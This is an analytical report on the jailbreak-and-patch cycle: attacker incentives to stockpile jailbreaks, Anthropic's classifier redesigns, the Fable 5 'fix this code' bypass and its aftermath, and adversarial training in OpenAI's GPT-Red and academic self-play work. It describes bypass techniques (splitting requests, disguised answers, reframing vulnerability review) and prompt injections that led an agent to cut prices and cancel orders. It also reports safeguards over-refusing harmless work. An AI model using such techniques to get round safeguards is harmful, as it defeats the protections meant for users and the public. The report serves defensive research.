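A criminal succeeds when the model helps complete a crime, and has little reason to tell anyone how the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works for one narrow task may be enough. It doesn't have to be new either, since criminals can copy methods that hobbyists publish.

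A group that uses its jailbreak rarely and does not sell it can escape both log reviews and the outside monitoring that Anthropic pays for. The known criminal jailbreaks therefore probably come disproportionately from careless users.

### Why keep a jailbreak for later?

An attacker may also choose to wait before using a jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay published in July 2026, gives a simple model of when waiting would benefit the attacker. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch. If the attacker saves it, they may be able to do more with it on a more capable future model, but it may have stopped working by then.

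Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let τ be the time in which AI capabilities double. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is what it would be worth if it did, which rises by 1 each time capabilities double. At the best moment to use the jailbreak, the gain from waiting slightly longer exactly offsets the added risk of losing it. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives the best delay:

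Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The maximum is there because an attacker cannot wait a negative amount of time. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, based on how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The formula then gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it today |
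|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is a year, an attacker should wait about 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. The exact timing isn't critical, since waiting only six months would still give an expected value of 1.7.

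The half-life matters most, and nobody has a good estimate of it for secret jailbreaks. The five-year row uses a figure for zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) that the essay cites from Ablon and Bogart. Known jailbreaks seem to stop working much sooner. 0DIN found that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing was complete. Developers may already have known about many of these jailbreaks, so secret ones could last longer.

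The same counts show a more serious problem with the model, which treats a jailbreak's survival as separate from the growth in capabilities. But the more capable AI model that an attacker is waiting for may come with new safeguards. If the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were among the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, only 12% survived the change, and Fable 5 would need to be more than eight times as useful to the attacker to justify the wait. On the same assumption, 70% survived the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 would have needed to be only 1.4 times as useful.

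The result also depends heavily on how the value of misuse grows. The essay assumes that it increases by the same amount with each doubling of capabilities, but acknowledges that it could grow faster or slower. If the value doubled each time, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately when h is less than τ and wait forever when h is greater. If the value levelled off because a somewhat better model was no more useful for the crime, the attacker would have less reason to wait.

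Another simplification is that the attacker uses the jailbreak once, either now or later. A careful group could use it sparingly in the meantime, which the essay also considers likely. Competition makes waiting less attractive to bounty hunters, because OpenAI's main reward went to whoever found the first universal jailbreak. But anyone who held back a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in April 2026 could have earned twice as much for it in July, if it still worked and nobody else had reported it.

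According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. This claim is based on reasoning about incentives and the comparison with zero-days rather than on a known stockpile. The model shows that waiting to use a jailbreak can be rational, but it doesn't show how many attackers wait.

In July 2026, a month after publicising his attack on Fable 5, the hobbyist Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Outsiders cannot check this claim without seeing the method. A finder may keep a jailbreak secret to prevent harm as easily as to profit from it later.

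Withholding also complicates the time-shift test, because researchers usually know when a jailbreak became public but not when somebody found it. Suppose an attacker discovers a method in 2025 and reveals it in 2027. If it works better on 2025 models than the attacks published that year, attackers will appear to have improved over those two years, even though at least one of them already had the method in 2025.

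## What does a patch change, and what does it cost?

Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can block the attack's wording, retrain a classifier to recognise the technique, retrain the model, redesign the safeguard, or act against the accounts that used the jailbreak. These patches differ in how soon they take effect, how many other attacks they stop, and how much trouble they cause for legitimate users.

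| Patch | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for one pattern | Very fast, since software can write one from a single example | Attacks with similar wording | Blocks harmless text that happens to match |
| Retrained classifier | Hours to days, or weeks if the rules need rewriting | The technique and many of its variants | False alarms on requests that resemble the attack |
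| Retrained model | Slowest, because users have to wait for a new version | Every copy of the new version, with or without a classifier | Can change answers to harmless requests too |
| Redesigned safeguard | Weeks to months | Often a whole attack class | Development work, and sometimes more computing |
| Account enforcement | Quick, once the developer notices the misuse | One account, whatever technique it uses | The developer has to keep and review customers' data |

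An account ban leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else, and the developer can only ban accounts whose activity it can see. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that this had "real costs" with customers. For a later version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised business customers a system that would store the data on infrastructure they controlled. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the model without data retention.

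Retraining is the only patch in the table that changes how the model itself tends to behave. Developers can retrain the model on examples of known attacks or against an automated attacker. But most published measurements of patches concern classifiers, which developers can replace without changing the model their customers use.

### Patching from a single example

A developer may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak to work from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a patch built from so few examples would generalize. They used six known attack strategies against three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened user input. For each strategy, they prepared new attacks of the same kind and variants that the patch would not have seen. For example, if a strategy encoded the request, the variant used a different code.

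They then compared five ways of patching the system. All five used a language model to write imitations of each jailbreak, up to 1,000 per strategy, for a range of other harmful requests. With one real example of each strategy, a retrained classifier reduced the attack success rate (here the share of test cases in which the attack worked) more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on variants. A filter that matched text patterns reduced the rate more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kind, but lost much more of its effect on variants than the classifier did.

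Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When retrained without them, the classifier still let through about 12% of attacks, counting both kinds together. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it let through about 1.3%.

Retraining also barely increased the number of harmless requests the classifier refused. This result probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues pointed out that the original classifier had probably never been trained on that collection, so some of the improvement may have come from training on it.

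A more important limitation is that the variants were static. Peng and colleagues chose them in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep revising until something got past the patch. They warned that attackers who knew how the patching worked might design attacks around it. In terms of the time-shift test, the experiment shows that a patch can stop earlier attacks and some close variants, but it provides little evidence about the attacks people would invent next.

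Fast patching also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer, but only after sending it. This delay is tolerable if serious misuse takes weeks of answers, as Anthropic expects, but the patch comes too late if one answer is enough.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Retraining a classifier on new examples cannot make up for information the classifier never receives. If it checks only half of a conversation, for example, an attacker can hide the harm in the other half. The developer then has to redesign the safeguard, as Anthropic did with the classifiers that protect its models against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

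Before these classifiers, the available defences did badly even on a narrow problem. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried only to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb, and found refusal training, training on known attacks, and common kinds of classifier all inadequate.

In January 2025, Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list might permit high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote both permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and software then translated, reworded and disguised them using known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results. An input classifier checked what the user sent, and an output classifier scored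 the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off. To cover a new danger, Anthropic could add a rule to the list and generate new training examples.

The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic could not have released it.

Anthropic used a sample of the red teamers' attempts to measure how much each safeguard contributed. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is probably low because the red teamers had softened their questions to get past the safeguards. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how often a jailbreak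 would work.

Anthropic then built a version that was practical to run. It expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. In an automated test with questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Adding the classifiers increased computing by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested.

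These were different systems, however. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the improved version had faced only automated attacks, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the resulting system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. In the public challenge that followed in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

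### The 2026 redesign

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a longer text and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to disguise its answer by using innocent words to stand for something else, which the output classifier could not detect because it did not have access to the question.

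These attacks made the model less capable. Anthropic tested two of them on a set of very difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive worse instructions. However, the large gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another method that does less damage.

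Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads the question and answer together. This made disguised answers easier to spot but took 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

The next version reduced the cost by working in two stages. A small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one for a decision. Anthropic could make the small classifier very sensitive without refusing more requests, because its flags only led to a second check.

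In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

Anthropic tested each version with people who tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

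| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red teamers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing needed, old system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

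The reduction in computing is large and easy to measure. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain because the vulnerabilities were so rare. If red teamers find vulnerabilities at random at a steady rate, they would still find no more than one in 198,000 queries nearly half the time in a system exactly as weak as the exchange classifier, and about 12% of the time even in the oldest system. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards along the way, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models. The table suggests that reading questions and answers together helped, but it can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

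Red teamers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but the two-stage version is a reason for caution. Although nobody in the bounty programme found a method that made it answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic described the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The baseline for that comparison is the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which came from a different test with different rules and a sample of only 5,000 conversations. The drop is about 32% when measured against the older system in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one, so the last step slightly increased refusals while greatly reducing the computing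 needed.

### The safety margin

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. As a precaution, Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones (all the numbers here are invented). It blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or 1,000, and catches 80 of the harmful ones. After the developer widens the margin, it blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, or 5,000, and catches 95 of the harmful ones. The service now stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 267 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be a good trade if the harmful requests could help someone start an epidemic, but not if they were for crude jokes.

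The false alarms affect some users more than others. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. A small average increase in refusals can therefore be a serious nuisance for people whose work most resembles what the developer is trying to block.

When a safeguard has a wide safety margin, more of the jailbreaks are minor ones that unlock only requests within that margin. These still count as bypasses, so a cautious developer may face more jailbreak reports than a careless one, even if the reports reveal nothing dangerous. This mattered in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a bypass of Fable 5.

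### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. In its launch announcement on 9 June 2026, the company admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and promised to refine them. Only the safeguards kept the public from the full abilities of Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Government bodies, private companies and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

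Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past them. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique, based on the account of Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave the model code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they presented the same work as ordinary repairs. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so its answers could also help an attacker.

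*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

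On 12 June the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, a source at the company told Axios. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

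Anthropic and the government agreed that the technique worked but disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its tests, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter saying that other models could do similar work and that withdrawing Fable 5 mainly hurt defenders.

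Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The government's side therefore comes mostly from officials' remarks to reporters. Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Another official, quoted by the privacy organisation IAPP, called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

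They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to patch the flaw. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and declined to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had not received any details.

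Anthropic has published stronger evidence than the government about what Amazon's technique achieved. It named the models that it tested, and the government released no example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models could not. But Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor is incomplete. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should stop, which includes developing exploits. The technique had therefore obtained at least one answer of a kind that the safeguards should have blocked, even if someone could have got the same answer elsewhere. Officials could reasonably worry about what else such a simple method might obtain from a model with Mythos-level abilities.

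The order probably had other causes besides the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, and officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Without those tensions, the same bypass might have led only to a routine patch.

### What the Fable 5 patch did

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that, according to a reported letter from the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

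Moussouris had predicted that no real fix was possible and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but she was right that the model would become less useful. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of it, and even the best patches in Peng and colleagues' experiment were noticeably weaker against variants. Variants are a particular problem here because the technique resembled an ordinary request to repair code, so a broader patch would also block more of the work programmers want the model to do.

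When the classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, the patch did little to stop an attacker from getting the information in Amazon's report. It could still stop someone from using the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 had.

Anthropic spent the following months reducing false alarms. On 7 August it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, and in its tests biology questions then sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5.1 then had 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them.

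Anthropic had therefore come to permit most of what Amazon's technique had obtained from Fable 5. This makes it hard to compare jailbreaks across dates. If an old attack gets an answer from a newer model, the safeguard may have weakened, or the developer may have decided that the answer was harmless. A fair time-shift test has to use tasks that the developer meant to block in every period.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

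The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

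| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Answers that match or greatly speed up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work on the first or second try |
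| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is already public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow technique had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because that one answer could be dangerous enough to need an immediate response.

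Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as serious because it would have given an attacker something new and valuable. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

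A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any patch. Severity rated this way is a sensible guide to what to patch first, because blocking an ability that anyone can get elsewhere causes false alarms and protects few people. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, and the company could have dealt with it without hurrying.

Under the same rule, one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity score of everyone else's jailbreaks, because the comparison includes other widely available AI models. The score may also depend on what the finder happened to try. Amazon's researchers used code with known vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find. The same technique might have revealed much more on harder code, but a capability gain of zero ends the scoring before anyone considers how broadly the technique works. To avoid this,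 reviewers would have to test the technique on harder targets before giving it a zero, which the draft does not require.

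## What happens when attacker and defender models are trained against each other?

Public jailbreaks make poor experiments because too much changes between one patch and the next. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by training an attacker model and a defender model against each other and saving copies of both along the way. This controlled version of the public cycle is set up much like hide-and-seek, but with language models as the players.

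The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and uses only internally. It specialises in prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated forerunner that the company used to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent.

### One round of GPT-Red's training

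Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop that OpenAI ran with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as searching the web or repairing some code, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text, usually in the result of a tool that the defender uses. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
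3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. It has a limited number of tries, and only the version it finally submits counts.
4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker then scores zero.
5. The system inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
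7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

To keep the contest realistic, the rules prevent GPT-Red from winning by altering things that no real attacker could reach. It can change one search result or a few unimportant files, for example, but not the defender's tools or the user's own instruction files. The defender is also rewarded for finishing its task, because a defender that ignored everything it read would resist every injection but be useless.

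GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, though less. A grader scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red learned to raise that score, and the defender learned to lower it. A filter rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate or reformat it, because such attacks give the user nothing new. The capability-gain score in Anthropic's draft severity scale is based on the same reasoning.

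### How the contest developed

Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics in separate, controlled runs. The defender had to obey a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker tried to make it break the rule. During training, the attacker's success rate against a given defender repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist the current approach and rose when the attacker found another.

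The attacks also became more complex. Early in training, attackers mostly made blunt attempts to override the defender's instructions. Later they began to exploit the defender's difficulty in telling its own reasoning from text that someone else had written. OpenAI had not seen this class of attack before, although another research group discovered it at about the same time. It was a new strategy, closer to the discovery of the ramp in hide-and-seek than to rewording a blocked prompt.

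A success rate that falls and rises could mean either escalation or cycling, so the researchers tested saved attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new. Read as a time-shift test, this result points to escalation, because the newest attackers could still beat old defenders and the oldest attackers had not become effective again against new ones. The defenders also improved, as their robustness on tests held out of training rose almost steadily.

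This test saved the attacker models, so each could write a new attack for whichever defender it faced. Tests of public jailbreaks usually replay old prompts, so they may understate what the people who wrote those prompts could do against a newer model.

To test whether attackers improved because their opponents changed or simply because they practised trial and error, Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against fixed defenders. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against unfamiliar ones, which suggests that facing a changing opponent mattered, though the researchers give no figures for this comparison. They do show that defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could test and revise its attacks.

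The time-shift result covers only one kind of task, and it could not have revealed a cycle longer than the training run. But OpenAI still has its old models, so it could also run a test that outsiders rarely can. It replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT-5 that had not taken part, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions.

### One defender or many

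In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An example with invented success rates shows why this might happen and how a second defender could help.

| Attacker's strategy | Against defender 1 | Against defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use attack X | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Always use attack Y | 30% | 50% | 40% |
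| Test the defender, then choose | 40% | 50% | 45% |

If the attacker faces only defender 1, attack X earns more reward than attack Y. Training makes X more common, so the attacker has fewer chances to improve at Y and may eventually stop trying it. Defender 1 might then learn to resist X and force the attacker to switch, but the attacker would still need only one attack at a time. If the attacker trains against both defenders, its best strategy is to keep both attacks and work out which one the current defender is vulnerable to.

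OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied population of defenders. In one demonstration, an early version of the attacker trained against nine fixed models, and the researchers then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor them to each model. Wallace and colleagues give no comparable figures for training against a single defender, so the size of the benefit from varying the defenders is unclear.

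### What GPT-5.6 gained

According to OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, using defenders up to GPT-5.5. It then used GPT-Red to generate injections to train GPT-5.6, so the two models did not train alongside each other.

However, a slower cycle runs between releases. OpenAI used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train each production model from GPT-5.2 on (or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement). Past models, including the most robust, then served as defenders when OpenAI trained GPT-Red. This is closer to the public cycle, in which attackers face a finished model and the developer responds in the next one.

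To test GPT-5.6, OpenAI held back several kinds of attack and task from its training.

| What OpenAI held out | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area (such as web search), and the whole area of agentic coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set |
| A new exercise in which GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a 2025 contest | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
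| Attacks that people had written for the same contest | None succeeded, once OpenAI had corrected one grading mistake |

The 50% to 89% range in the first row comes from different test sets, so it does not show that robustness improved. In the worst case, nearly half of the attacks appeared to succeed, although some of these may have been grading errors. OpenAI had deliberately chosen strong attacks for part of this test. By contrast, OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (attacks placed in the user's own message to override the developer's instructions) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without information about how the testers chose the attacks.

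The biggest improvement was against attacks that confuse a model about its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled runs are better evidence that training against a learning attacker increases robustness. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities had not declined and that it did not refuse legitimate requests by default.

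In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red also succeeded outside the simulations, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a copy of the agent, it got the real one to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

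However, GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. It could revise its attacks during the new exercise, but that tests GPT-5.6 less than a long training run against it would. The human attacks were even older. These results show how well GPT-5.6 resisted the previous generation of attackers, and the next generation may do better.

The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, which Wallace and colleagues list among the areas where GPT-Red needs more training. OpenAI searches for universal jailbreaks separately and planned to keep running automated tests after releasing GPT-5.6.

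### Four experiments with jailbreaks

Other researchers have trained attackers and defenders specifically on jailbreaks, using smaller open-weight models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The attacker wins if it gets the defender to give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless request.

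*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained separate attacker and defender models in turn, because playing both roles could pull one model in opposite directions. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also used separate models. The attacker analyzed its failed attempts and suggested new strategies, and the defender then trained on the attacks that had worked.

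*Adversarial Attack-Defense Co-Evolution for LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE-Safety, which adds a tree search. The attacker explores sequences of changes to a request and spends more time on the promising branches. Both models then train on the results of this search.

| System | Compared with | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | The same model trained on fixed attacks | 74% originally, 51% after training on fixed attacks, 37% after self-play |
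| Lifelong Safety Alignment | The defender before it trained | 73% before, 7% after two rounds |
| MAGIC | Self-RedTeam | 70% originally, 44% with Self-RedTeam, 20% with MAGIC |
| ACE-Safety | Ten other defences | 65% with no defence, 12% with the best rival, 9% with ACE-Safety |

The four systems were tested differently, so the rows are not a ranking. The figures for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC are shares of adversarial prompts from the same public collection, but the two used models of different sizes and different judges. The figure for Lifelong Safety Alignment is the share of 100 harmful goals for which at least one of eight attempts worked. The figure for ACE-Safety is an average over four models and three outside attack methods.

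Self-RedTeam provides the most direct evidence that training against a changing attacker can help. Both versions in the table had extra training to keep them good at conversation, but the one trained against a changing attacker was considerably harder to jailbreak than the one trained on fixed data. Older forum-style jailbreaks, however, succeeded about 10% of the time against either version. Perhaps fixed training data is enough when the test attacks are old and familiar.

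In MAGIC, co-training balanced safety and usefulness better than training against a fixed attacker, but it did not give the lowest attack success rate. Wen and colleagues found that only 13% of adversarial prompts succeeded against a defender trained against a fixed attacker, compared with 20% for full MAGIC. But that defender complied with only 81% of harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% for MAGIC. In ACE-Safety, by contrast, keeping the attacker fixed clearly weakened the defender.

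MAGIC's large lead over Self-RedTeam also depends partly on the test. Wen and colleagues used the same judge model to train MAGIC and to score the results in the table, while Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam mainly with a different one. When GPT-4o judged the two systems against five outside attack methods, MAGIC still did better against all five, but by only about 4 to 12 percentage points.

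Lifelong Safety Alignment shows the rounds most clearly. In this table, a dash marks a combination for which the researchers gave no result.

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Separate model that never took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | – | – | 39% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | – | 57% |
| After round 2 | – | 9% | 7% | 60% |

The first round of defence training cut the attacker's success rate from 73% to 4%, and the attacker recovered only to 9%. Fiction and role-play had been the most common kind of successful strategy, at about a quarter of the total, but fell to less than 5% once the defender was retrained. This shift is good evidence that the attacker was responding to the patch.

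These results are weaker evidence of escalation because the table doesn't include the new attacker against the original defender or the old attacker against the final defender, the two comparisons a time-shift test most needs. The separate model partly makes up for this because it stayed the same throughout. Attacks on it became much more successful in the first round, but their success rate rose only three percentage points in the second, which is too little to be sure of further improvement with 100 goals.

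Models trained to be safe often refuse to write attacks, so the attacker in each of these contests started with some strategies or training. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks, and Wen and colleagues taught theirs 20 known ways of rewriting a request. Some of these attackers' skill therefore came from the public cycle of jailbreaks and patches, including work that people had already done to jailbreak other models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) instead trains an attacker alone until it stops refusing, then introduces a defender that also learns.

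### Could the contest end with a safe model?

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it would. A judge scores the answer to each prompt, giving harmful answers negative scores. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero and that the two models reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

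The defender could always switch to refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If its answers to some prompt scored below zero on average, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the models would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender's average score must therefore be at least zero on every prompt.

A defender can have a good average score and still occasionally give a harmful answer. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best available answer to every possible prompt. Because the defender can always refuse, every answer it gives in this equilibrium must score at least zero.

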